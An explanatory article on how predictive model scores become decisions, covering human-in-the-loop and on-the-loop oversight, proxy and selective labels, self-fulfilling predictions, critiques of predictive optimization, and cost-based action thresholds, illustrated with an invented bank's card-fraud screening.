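# From model predictions to decisions: when a system should act alone and when a person should be involved

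## The parts of a decision based on a model's score

A predictive model is a computer program that uses records of past cases to estimate something unknown about a new one. Banks use such models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, and email services to identify spam. "Prediction" here covers both future events and existing facts that are unknown, such as the disease a patient has or the fault that stopped a machine. The model produces a number for each case, called the score. What then happens to the borrower or the defendant depends on how someone has arranged to use the score, and on whether a person looks at the case before anything happens, while it happens, afterwards or never.

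Several fields have worked on parts of this arrangement. Decision theory studies how to choose an action when the outcome is uncertain, and machine learning supplies the models. Decades ago, engineers and psychologists who designed controls for aircraft and undersea vehicles asked how much of a task a machine should take over. More recently, lawmakers have begun to require human oversight of some automated systems.

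### What a prediction leaves open

A prediction affects people only once a person or a rule uses it, and the rule needs more than the prediction. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, 2023) gives the example of a bank whose model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay a loan. To decide whether to lend, the bank must also know its profit if the applicant repays, its loss if the applicant defaults, and what the same money would earn in another line of business, none of which the model provides. If the bank raises its interest rate, it earns more from each repaid loan, so the lowest probability of repayment it can accept falls, even if the model's estimates stay the same.

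*Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) describes a decision problem in decision-theoretic terms, as a set of actions *a*, a set of possible states of the world *θ*, and a payoff *U*(*a*, *θ*) for each action and state. The decision-maker picks an action before knowing the state. A prediction gives a probability *p*(*θ*) for each state, and the best response to it is the action with the largest sum of *p*(*θ*) × *U*(*a*, *θ*) over all states. The model supplies *p*, but someone else has to list the actions and set *U*.

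That second job is easy to overlook because a model's output looks like an answer. *Redeeming Data Science by Decision Modelling* (2023) argues for keeping probability and value separate. A model can give the chance that a customer will leave, but the firm needs a separate account of its preferences to judge what losing that customer would mean. *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics* (2014) describes the same gap from the perspective of operations research, the field that plans things like stock levels and delivery routes. Machine learning had concentrated on predicting quantities, and it remained unclear how to get from a good prediction to a good decision.

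Predictions and decisions are also judged differently. Anyone can measure a prediction's accuracy by comparing it with what happened. Scantamburlo and her co-authors point out that a decision has no such "ground truth", only the purpose it served and the consequences it had. A bank that makes a loan with a 95% chance of repayment may still have decided well even if it loses its money.

Scantamburlo and colleagues distinguish the "prediction-modeler" from the "decision-maker" and observe that the two roles are often filled by different departments or even different companies. The modeler, typically a data scientist, wants accuracy. The decision-maker might be a bank manager who wants profit or a doctor who wants a healthy patient, and is usually the only one of the two who knows how much harm a mistake does. A software supplier that ships a bank a model with the cut-off fixed at 50% is in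 effect making part of the bank's decision without knowing how much the bank loses when it is wrong.

The same paper goes further and argues that a model cannot be unfair by itself. It holds that the risk scores of COMPAS, an American tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, do not discriminate against anyone until judges act on them. This is right about where the harm occurs, but prediction and decision are harder to separate in a courtroom, where a judge who reads "high risk" on a form has received something close to advice. The paper's more practical point still holds. A decision rule that treats two groups fairly at one cut-off may treat them unfairly at another, so nobody can certify a model as fair without knowing how the decision-maker will use it.

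The list of possible actions deserves as much care as the payoffs, since it rarely contains only "act" and "do not act". *From Data to Knowledge to Action* (2020) notes that probabilities can also guide decisions about whether to collect more information first, which takes money and time. Asking a person to look at the case is one way to collect more information.

### An invented bank and its card payments

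Suppose a bank screens 10,000 card payments for fraud, and its model sorts them into four groups.

| Payments | Probability of fraud | Expected frauds | Expected genuine payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0.2% | 18 | 8,982 |
| 800 | 5% | 40 | 760 |
| 150 | 20% | 30 | 120 |
| 50 | 90% | 45 | 5 |
| **10,000** | | **133** | **9,867** |

The bank can let a payment through, block it, or pass it to an analyst. A missed fraud costs $200, a wrongly blocked payment $20, and a review by an analyst $4. Real costs vary between payments, but this example uses a single figure for each type of cost to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

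The table treats the scores as probabilities, but many models' scores are not. A score of 0.2 may mean only that a payment looks more suspicious than one scored 0.1. Probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that about 20% of the payments given a 20% probability of fraud turn out to be fraudulent. The invented bank's probabilities are calibrated, but a real bank would have to check its scores against actual fraud rates before using them this way.

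A decision can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is acting on a case that did not call for it, which for this bank means blocking a genuine payment. A false negative is failing to act on a case that did call for it, which means letting a fraud through. The labels depend on what counts as acting. If a lender treats granting a loan as the act, a false positive is a loan to someone who then defaults, and a false negative is turning away someone who would have repaid.

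If the bank blocks only the 50 most suspicious payments, it should expect 5 false positives and 88 false negatives. If it also blocks the 150 payments in the 20% group, it should expect to stop another 30 frauds and turn away another 120 genuine customers, for a total of 125 false positives and 58 false negatives. Both rules use the same model, and the bank cannot tell from the probabilities alone which rule is better. It also needs to know the costs of the two kinds of error. From these it can derive its action threshold, the probability above which acting has a lower expected cost than not acting.

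In deferral, the system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. A bank that defers usually sets two thresholds. The system lets through payments that score below the lower one, blocks those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to the analyst. The range between the thresholds is the review band. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides alone. If the analyst saw only the 150 payments in the 20% group, coverage would be 98.5%.

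### Before the act, during it, or after a complaint

There are four common ways to involve a person in such a system. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person decides or approves, so the payment is held for the analyst. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can stop it. Under full automation, the system acts and no person sees the case unless someone complains or an audit picks it. With appeal afterwards, a person reconsiders a decision that has already taken effect, after someone complains about it.

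Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop" differ in their causal role. When a human is in the loop, the process produces no output without that person's contribution. When a human is on the loop, the process runs by default, and the person can redirect it. For example, if payments pile up while an analyst is at lunch, the analyst is in the loop, but if they go through, the analyst is either on the loop or not involved at all.

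By this test, a person whose sign-off is compulsory is in the loop even if signing off has become routine, because the output cannot take effect without it. Someone who watches and chooses not to intervene makes no causal difference to that output. Baum and Laux still see a purpose in such watching, because the person would have vetoed a defective output. However, the record of an uneventful day looks the same whether the supervisor was attentive or absent.

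Baum and Laux use "on the loop" for a person who watches the system live, reviews its past operations at intervals, or sets limits in advance and can revise them based on how the system behaves. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) applies their scheme to tutors who read the logs of students' conversations with an AI system and give feedback on its answers. This feedback can improve only later answers, because the student has already read the earlier ones. For card payments, it makes sense to keep "on the loop" for a person who can still stop the system's action. A weekly audit may lead the bank to change its thresholds and may well be worth having, but it comes too late to help a customer whose card has already been declined.

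Some writers use a separate term, "over the loop", for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), control in the loop is the strongest and slowest form, control on the loop is faster but relies on vigilance, which declines over time, and control over the loop scales well but detects harm to individuals late. The book recommends combining the three according to the stakes, with a person approving each case only if it exceeds a certain value or involves vulnerable people.

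Appeals can correct only the errors that someone notices and can contest. A customer knows at once when the bank blocks a genuine payment, but a cardholder may find out about a missed fraud from a statement weeks later, when the money has gone. A rejected borrower can complain but cannot prove that he would have repaid.

Part of the confusion around these terms comes from their history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to three sources: aviation, where the person is there to prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the person's responses train the model further. All three meanings come together in AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions with tools, such as running code or sending messages. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) explain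 the phrase's popularity more harshly, comparing it with "greenwashing" because it suggests safety while hiding what the person does and what effect that has. They would drop the loop metaphor for most deployed decision systems. The terms are still useful if a description also states what happens when the person does nothing and how long the person has to respond.

### Degrees and stages of automation

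Graded scales of automation began with research on undersea vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people control these vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. An operator on the surface had to work through murky water and over a delayed, noisy link, so leaving some of the work to a computer was attractive. To describe how much the computer could take on, they proposed a scale of ten levels, each giving it more authority than the one before.

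The middle of the scale matters most for the bank. In a later version of the scale, quoted by Baum and Laux, the computer at level 5 "executes that suggestion if the human approves", and at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". The levels are only one step apart, but if nobody responds, the payment waits at level 5, while at level 6 the system goes ahead. Baum and Laux therefore treat the scale as a measure of degree that misses a difference in kind.

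A single level for a whole system is also a problem because most systems do several things. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. This fits the definition in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, under which a function is automated when a device or system independently does what a human used to do.

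The bank's system can thus be almost fully automated in its first two functions and hardly at all in its last. It collects the amount, place and merchant of every payment and computes a probability without anyone's help, while the analyst may keep the power to block a card. This split makes sense partly because no team could read 10,000 payments as fast as customers make them. Mistakes in gathering or analysis also do no harm if someone catches them before the action, whereas wrongly blocking a card affects the customer.

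With this split, though, an analyst who sees only the payments that the model has marked as suspicious cannot find any of the 18 frauds expected in the lowest group, however good the analyst's judgment is. Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. Here, the automated stages determine which mistakes the analyst can correct.

### When a person's involvement is worth its cost

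No single action suits all 10,000 payments. Letting them all through would cost the bank $26,600 in fraud. Blocking them all would stop the fraud but cost $197,340 in wrongly blocked payments. Sending every payment to an analyst would cost $40,000, more than the fraud itself, even if the analyst never made a mistake.

The $4 cost of a review doesn't include the effects of delays or analysts' mistakes. A customer may have to wait at a till while an analyst checks the payment, and the analyst may release a fraud that the system would have blocked. But an analyst may also recognise a genuine payment that the model got wrong, or a kind of fraud that was missing from the model's past cases. The bank, like a hospital or court that uses a model, therefore has to work out in which cases involving a person prevents more harm than it adds through expense, delay and new errors.

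## Does the prediction concern what the action changes?

An action threshold is of little use if the model's probability is unrelated to what the action would achieve. Before setting one, an organisation has to check which outcome the model predicts, how much the action would change that outcome, how earlier decisions shaped the records, and what will happen to the outcome once people act on the scores. A model can predict its target accurately and still fail any of these checks.

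### When the label stands for something else

A model learns from past cases labelled with the recorded outcome it is supposed to predict. The outcome that matters is often hard to observe, so developers use a recorded proxy instead. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives several examples. COMPAS predicts re-arrest or failure to appear in court, because nobody has a record of every crime. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a US county uses to decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment, predicts whether a child will enter foster care or the family will be reported again. Arrests also depend on where the police patrol, and reports on whom the neighbours suspect.

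The best-known case comes from American health care, where hospitals used a commercial model to choose patients for a programme of extra help. Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). The programme was meant for people with complex medical needs, but the model predicted what each patient's care would cost. Although cost was a plausible stand-in for need, since sicker patients tend to cost more, American health care has spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, a Black patient whose care costs $5,000 is on average sicker than a White patient whose care costs the same.

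Obermeyer's team had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large health system. They compared the two groups' chronic conditions and biomarkers (measurements such as blood pressure) at each level of predicted risk, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*. Among patients the model classed as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with similar scores, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. The team calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they retrained the model on a combination of health and cost, the bias fell by 84%, HealthExec reports.

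Checking the model's cost predictions against actual costs would not have revealed the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that the model would have passed a conventional validity test, because cost is a reliable and well-measured quantity. When a label is bad, cases with the same score differ systematically in what the organisation cares about. To detect such differences, the organisation needs a second measure, closer to its real aim, for at least a sample of cases.

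The invented bank could run such a test too. If it labels a payment as fraud whenever the customer disputes it, then unnoticed thefts count as genuine payments, and a purchase that the customer regrets and falsely denies making counts as fraud. Analysts could investigate a sample of payments at each score to see how often the label is wrong.

### High risk and high benefit

Even with a perfect label, a prediction of risk doesn't identify whom the action would help most. Suppose a treatment lowers the risk of a heart attack from 40% to 38% for one group of 100 patients and from 15% to 5% for another group of 100, and there is only enough treatment for 100 people. If nobody were treated, the expected number of heart attacks would be 55. A doctor who ranks patients by risk would treat the first group and prevent an expected 2 of them, while a doctor who ranks patients by benefit would treat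 the second group and prevent 10.

The model in this example may be perfectly accurate about risk, but the doctor needs two probabilities for each patient, one with the treatment and one without. The benefit is the difference between them. No patient's record can show both outcomes, so estimating the benefit requires comparing similar people who did and did not receive the treatment, ideally in a randomized trial. The warning sign is that the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated people doesn't grow with the risk score. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a student has a high predicted risk of dropping out because the family is moving to another city. Tutoring will do much less for that student than for one who is failing a course.

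The same question applies to the health programme. Even if a model measured illness perfectly and found the sickest patients, the hospital would still be assuming that they gain most from extra help.

In some decisions a prediction is enough, and Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, set out when. They contrast a person who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella with a policymaker who faces a drought and wonders whether to pay for a rain dance. Let *X*₀ be the action, *Y* the outcome (rain) and *π* the payoff. The effect of the action on the payoff has two parts:

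d*π*/d*X*₀ = ∂*π*/∂*X*₀ + (∂*π*/∂*Y*) × (∂*Y*/∂*X*₀)

The value of an action can be divided into two parts. The first is what the action is worth at a given level of rain, so estimating it requires a prediction of rain. The second is the value of a change in rain multiplied by the amount of rain the action causes, so estimating it requires knowing how the action affects rain. The second part is zero for an umbrella because it has no effect on rain, while the first is zero for a rain dance because it is worth nothing unless it brings rain.

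Blocking a card payment is similar to taking an umbrella. The block doesn't affect whether the person paying is a thief, but it prevents the loss if he is. If every missed fraud costs the same, blocking therefore saves the most on the riskiest payments.

Kleinberg and colleagues' own example is hip and knee replacement. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within the year goes through it for little or no benefit. From a sample of 7.4 million people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, they took the 98,090 who had one of these operations in 2010. Of these, 4.2% died between one and twelve months afterwards. They left out deaths in the first month, since the surgery might have caused them. They fitted a model on 65,395 patients using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on the rest.

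Among the riskiest 10% of patients in the test, 24.2% died in that period. For the riskiest 1%, the paper reports a death rate of 43.5% in its table but 56% in its text. In a simulation covering all of Medicare, giving the operations of the riskiest 10% to other eligible patients avoided 10,512 futile operations and redirected $158 million a year. It also postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

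This works only if the patients who lose their operations would not have benefited unusually from them. The researchers found that doctor visits for joint pain, physical therapy and joint injections did not vary significantly with predicted mortality. Wang and colleagues reply that patients recover at different speeds, value the operation differently, and may prefer to take the chance. They object less to a rule confined to the riskiest 1%. That distinction seems reasonable because these patients' chance of dying within the year is high enough to outweigh most differences in benefit. If the rule covered the riskiest 10%, then for each futile operation avoided, almost four patients who would have lived to benefit from theirs would have to wait.

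### Records that past decisions shaped

Training data record what happened under the decisions people were already making. In one well-known case, a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower-risk. As Wang and colleagues explain, hospitals were more likely to put asthma patients in intensive care, where better treatment reduced their risk. The pattern in the records was real, but a hospital that used the score to decide who could do without intensive care would have denied asthma patients the treatment that had protected them.

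The warning sign here is a known risk factor that appears to lower risk. Any lung specialist would find it odd that asthma seems to protect people with pneumonia. Finding such a pattern requires a model that people can inspect and someone who knows the field well enough to be surprised. If the model relies on thousands of variables at once, the same mistake may go unnoticed.

Past decisions can also leave some outcomes unobserved, a problem called selective labels. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a court learns whether defendants offend on release only if a judge releases them. Wang and colleagues find this problem in commercial products. Upstart, which assesses borrowers, has data on defaults only for people who received loans, and HireVue, which assesses job applicants, trains its models on people who have already been hired.

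Cases with unknown outcomes are unlikely to resemble those with known outcomes. A judge who releases a few defendants with long criminal records may have chosen them for a reason the database doesn't record, such as a relative's promise to bring them to court. A model trained on those few would underestimate the risk of detained defendants with similar records. Testing it on more released defendants would not expose the error, because the test data would also exclude those who were detained.

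An organisation can find the gap by counting how many past cases in each range of scores have a known outcome. If our bank always blocks the 50 payments in its top group, it will never see directly whether 45 of them are still frauds, because a genuine customer who pays with another card leaves the same record as a thief who gives up. Letting a small random share of these payments through would show the true rate, but would also let some fraud through.

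### Predictions that help to bring about the outcome

Acting on a prediction may cause the predicted outcome. A court that sets higher bail because of a high risk score can make the defendant more likely to reoffend, and a lender that charges a risky borrower more can make default more likely. Wang and colleagues cite both as effects that standard machine learning leaves out.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. A hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with the longest expected survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. The hospital therefore withdraws treatment from the patients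 radiotherapy would have helped, and they die sooner, as the model predicted.

An invented example shows why routine monitoring can miss this. Of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of 100 with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without. Under the old policy, everyone receives radiotherapy and 100 patients survive. Under the new policy, the patients with fast-growing tumours don't receive it, and 80 patients survive. Hospitals often judge a model by its discrimination, or how well it ranks patients, which is usually measured by the AUC. Here the AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are further apart, so the model looks better even though 20 more patients die.

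Conversely, if doctors treat high-risk patients successfully, their outcomes become more like everyone else's and the AUC falls. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might then withdraw a model that was saving lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC implies in a simple setting, where the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups.

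| Earlier policy | New policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | Treat patients likely to have a bad outcome | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Treat everyone | Treat patients likely to have a bad outcome | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat no one | Treat patients likely to have a good outcome | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat everyone | Treat patients likely to have a good outcome | Harmful | Beneficial |

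The radiotherapy case belongs in the last row. Real hospitals rarely fit this setting neatly, since doctors already treat some patients and not others, but the table still shows that a high AUC after deployment does not prove safety.

Good calibration doesn't show that using a model helps patients either. The same paper proves, in the same setting, that if a model's probabilities match outcomes both before and after the hospital starts using it, then the model has changed no outcomes. Either the hospital treats the same patients as before, or it has changed treatment only for patients to whom it makes no difference. In the radiotherapy example, the model's 40% survival estimate for fast-growing tumours becomes wrong when actual survival drops to 20%. The estimate would also become wrong if survival improved, which would be a good result.

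The failure shows in the outcomes of the people whose treatment changed. Comparing outcomes before and after the model's introduction is a start, but other things in the hospital may have changed in the same months. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly assigns clinicians to work with or without the model and compares their patients' outcomes. They also note that monitoring guidance from the American and European medicines regulators focuses on predictive performance, which would miss the radiotherapy failure.

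### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues use several of these faults to argue against a whole class of systems, which they call "predictive optimization". These systems use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about that person based on the prediction. The class excludes software that applies hand-written eligibility rules and programs that imitate human essay graders. Wang and colleagues went through 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and examined eight consequential ones, including COMPAS, the Allegheny tool and the health-cost model.

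They raise seven objections to each. Three are the problems described above: predictions that do not estimate what an intervention will do, labels that do not measure the real aim, and data that do not match the cases the system will handle. The other four are as follows.

- Social outcomes are hard to predict at all. COMPAS had 137 variables available and did about as well as a simple formula with two, or as people with little or no expertise in criminal justice.
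- When two groups have different rates of the outcome, a calibrated model cannot in general give them equal false positive rates, and no technical repair removes the conflict.
- A proper appeals process takes staff and time, which eats into the savings that justified automation. In the Netherlands, a welfare fraud system wrongly accused 30,000 parents, who had no effective way to contest it.
- People adapt to the score. A proposal to give donated kidneys to the patients who would gain the most years of life failed partly because it would have discouraged patients from looking after their own kidneys.

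Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default and that the developer must show how a particular system avoids the seven flaws. They suggest alternatives, including lotteries among qualified applicants and simple public categories, like the age groups and occupations that American states used to allocate the first COVID-19 vaccines.

Their evidence that the faults recur is stronger than their evidence of how much harm the faults do. They chose the eight cases because the stakes were high and the tools were widespread. They also separate concrete evidence from partial or circumstantial evidence, and all seven entries for Velogica, a life-insurance tool, are partial or circumstantial.

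The main reply is that people who decide without a model have many of the same faults. A judge also learns only about the defendants who were released, and a doctor who remembers asthma patients doing well can draw the same wrong lesson. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgment as noisy, costly and biased. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, compared an algorithm with judges' decisions to jail or release defendants before trial, and found that judges seem to respond to noise as if it were signal. In the paper's simulation, following the algorithm reduced crime and lowered the percentage of African-Americans and Hispanics in jail. The result depends on estimating what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the study also had to deal with selective labels.

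In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculate the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. In each case they find a "free lunch", meaning that the benefits come at no net cost to the public budget. But they ask for more development and careful evaluation, and do not claim that governments should necessarily expand these systems. Their position is closer to Wang and colleagues' demand for evidence than the two titles suggest.

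The reply is strongest where a person is already making the prediction. A bail judge has to guess what a defendant will do, so a flawed model may still be an improvement. The reply is much weaker when a system adds prediction to a decision that did not depend on it. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that drops its minimum driving age and grants licences based on each applicant's predicted risk of an accident. The alternative is an age limit and a driving test, which a teenager can understand and plan for, so the failings of human judges do not justify using the model.

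## Setting the threshold from the costs of errors

When a prediction suits the decision, the organisation still has to choose the probability above which it will act. If the probabilities are calibrated, it can calculate this threshold from the costs of false positives and false negatives.

### The rule for two actions

Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the bank blocks the payment, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so blocking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Letting the payment through has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Blocking is cheaper when

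(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

Adding *p* × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < *p* × (C_FP + C_FN), so the bank should block when

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. A wrongful block costs the hypothetical bank $20 and a missed fraud costs it $200, so its threshold is 20/220, or about 9.1%. A payment with a 20% probability of fraud has an expected cost of $40 if the bank lets it through and $16 if the bank blocks it, so the bank should block it. At a 5% probability, the expected costs are $10 and $19, so the bank should let the payment through.

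The bank therefore blocks the 200 payments in its top two groups. Its errors cost $14,100, made up of $2,500 for 125 wrongful blocks and $11,600 for 58 missed frauds. With a threshold of 50%, it would block only the top group and pay $17,700, and with no blocking it would pay $26,600. If it lowered the threshold to block the 5% group as well, its costs would rise to $21,300.

The bank is right to block the 150 payments in the 20% group even though most of them are genuine. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) makes the same point about a large credit card transaction that is probably legitimate. People still use a 50% cut-off partly because software sets it by default. Classifiers in scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, label a case positive when its probability exceeds 0.5. The library's guide, *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, calls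 this default "most certainly not ideal for most use cases".

### When correct decisions also have costs

Correct decisions can also have costs or bring gains, so Elkan's general form uses a cost matrix with one entry for each combination of action and true class.

| | Negative case | Positive case |
|---|---|---|
| Do not act | c₀₀ | c₀₁ |
| Act | c₁₀ | c₁₁ |

Comparing the expected costs of the two rows, as before, gives the threshold

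*p*\* = (c₁₀ − c₀₀) / (c₁₀ − c₀₀ + c₀₁ − c₁₁)

The threshold depends only on the difference between the two costs in each column. Elkan requires both differences to be positive, so that a mistake always costs more than the correct decision. If acting costs less than not acting even in negative cases, the organisation should always act and needs no threshold.

Elkan warns that people can easily measure the entries in a cost matrix from different baselines. His example is a matrix published with a set of German loan records. It assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer, 5 to lending to a defaulter, and 0 to both correct decisions. But refusing an applicant leaves the bank with the same cash whether or not he would have repaid, so the two refusals should have the same entry. A consistent matrix assigns 0 to either refusal, 5 to a default, and −1 (a gain) to a repaid loan.

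Both matrices give the same threshold, a 1/6 probability of default, because the differences within each column are the same. The published matrix gives a wrong answer only if someone uses it to calculate how much money the bank has. Mixing the two matrices is a worse mistake because it changes the threshold. If the bank counts the profit on a good loan as a gain when it lends and again as a loss when it refuses, the threshold rises to 2/7, or about 29%. The bank will then lend to people with a 20% chance of default and lose an average of 0.2 units on each of them.

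### The same rule in medicine and weather forecasting

Doctors and weather forecasters have their own versions of this rule. In medicine it is known as the threshold model, which the physicians Pauker and Kassirer developed to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give their formula as

*P*ₜ = 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*)

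Here *B* is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and *H* is the net harm of treating a patient who does not. Multiplying the top and bottom by *H* gives *H* / (*H* + *B*), which is the bank's rule with *H* as the cost of a false positive and *B* as the cost of a false negative.

When a treatment is meant to prevent an event, such as a second blood clot, a doctor using the formula can count that event twice, once as the disease and once as the harm to the patient. Djulbegovic and colleagues avoid this by assuming the patient is predisposed to clots and asking how high the risk of another clot must be to justify treatment. In the simplest case, that threshold is the risk of harm from the treatment divided by the fraction of clots it prevents. Suppose an anticoagulant causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents half of all clots. If a patient thinks a bleed is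 as bad as a clot, the threshold is 2% / 0.5, or 4%.

Meteorologists use the cost-loss ratio. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the model behind it to work by Ångström in 1922. Protecting against bad weather costs *C* whether or not the weather arrives, and failing to protect costs *L* if it does. With these entries in Elkan's matrix, the threshold is *C* / (*C* + *L* − *C*), or *C*/*L*. Richardson cites estimates of 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. A road authority with a ratio of 0.125 should grit its roads when the chance of ice exceeds 12.5%.

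Because these ratios differ so much, a forecaster who issues only "yes" or "no" helps some users but not others. Richardson examined five-day forecasts of whether more than a millimetre of rain or snow would fall in a day, and measured the share of a perfect forecast's savings that each user would obtain. Users with a ratio near 0.3 obtained up to 40%, while those below 0.2 or above 0.6 gained nothing. When the forecast gave a probability and users set their own thresholds, all of them gained more than from the yes-or-no forecast. By the same measure, the invented bank obtains 47% of the possible savings at its own threshold and 33% at the usual threshold of 50%.

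### Net benefit and decision curves

Working out a total in dollars requires both costs, and a doctor may know only how the two compare. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a way to evaluate a model that needs only the threshold, *t*. Let TP be the number of positive cases acted on, FP the number of false positives and *n* the number of all cases. Then

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

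The factor *t*/(1 − *t*) equals C_FP/C_FN. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* describes it as an "exchange rate" that converts harm into units of benefit. At the bank's threshold it is 0.1, so ten wrongful blocks cancel out one stopped fraud. Per 10,000 payments, the bank stops 75 frauds and wrongly blocks 125 payments, so its net benefit is 0.0075 − 0.0125 × 0.1 = 0.00625. This is equivalent to stopping 62.5 frauds with no wrongful blocks. At $200 each, those frauds come to $12,500, which is the difference between $26,600 and $14,100.

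A decision curve plots a model's net benefit over a range of thresholds and compares it with the net benefit of acting on every case and of acting on none. Here are three points on the bank's curve.

| Threshold | Using the model | Blocking everything | Blocking nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0106 | 0.0033 | 0 |
| 9.1% | 0.00625 | −0.0854 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.0040 | −0.9734 | 0 |

The comparison can show that a model with respectable statistics is useless for a particular decision. Another paper with the main title *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) describes two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One had an AUC of 0.67 but poor calibration, and the other had an AUC of 0.61. A doctor could not tell from these statistics which model to use. The decision curve showed that using either model was worse than offering a biopsy to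 every man with a raised blood marker, unless the threshold was above 30%. Few men would require a 30% risk of cancer before agreeing to a biopsy.

In the same paper, Vickers and colleagues argue against waiting for a statistically significant difference in net benefit before adopting a model. They compare the choice to taking one of two buses to a station. If one bus appears to arrive on time 70% of the time and the other 67%, the traveller should take the first, even though the difference may be due to chance, because he has to take one of them. In their hypothetical biopsy study, even 250,000 patients would give little chance of a significant result at a threshold of 5%. This reasoning works when the costs cover everything that matters, including the expense of installing the model. If they leave something out, a very small advantage is a weak reason to change a working practice. Vickers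 and colleagues would use the remaining uncertainty to decide whether further research is worthwhile.

### Where the costs come from

Some costs are in an organisation's records. A bank can look up what it refunded after each fraud, how long its staff spent on the complaint, and how many customers closed their accounts after a wrongful block. The last figure needs a comparison with similar customers whose payments went through, because some people would have left anyway.

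Other costs depend on the values of the people affected. Djulbegovic and colleagues include a number for how bad a patient considers the harm of treatment relative to that of the disease. In the anticoagulant example, a patient who thinks a bleed is twice as bad as a clot has a threshold of 8% instead of 4%. Two patients with a 6% risk could therefore both be right to make opposite choices. Few people can put a number on how bad a bleed is, so it is easier to ask how many unnecessary treatments they would accept to prevent one bad outcome. A doctor who would do up to nine unneeded biopsies to find one cancer has a threshold of 10%.

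We can also work backwards from a threshold already in use to see how it weighs the two kinds of error. A threshold *t* makes sense only if a false negative is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false positive. A bank that blocks payments at 50% is therefore acting as though a missed fraud is no worse than a wrongful block. When managers see this, they may realise they never meant it. The threshold may reflect habit or the number of staff available rather than anyone's considered view of the harm, so the implied ratio should only be a starting point for discussion.

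When people cannot agree on the costs, they can test whether the disagreement affects the decision. If a missed fraud costs $200, the bank should block the same 200 payments whether a wrongful block costs $11 or $49, because the threshold stays between 5% and 20%. Two managers who argue for $15 and $40 therefore don't need to agree on a figure. If one of them argues for $60 instead, the disagreement matters, because that cost would raise the threshold to 23% and the bank should then stop blocking the 20% group. In that case, the bank has a reason to pay for better evidence about the cost of a wrongful block.

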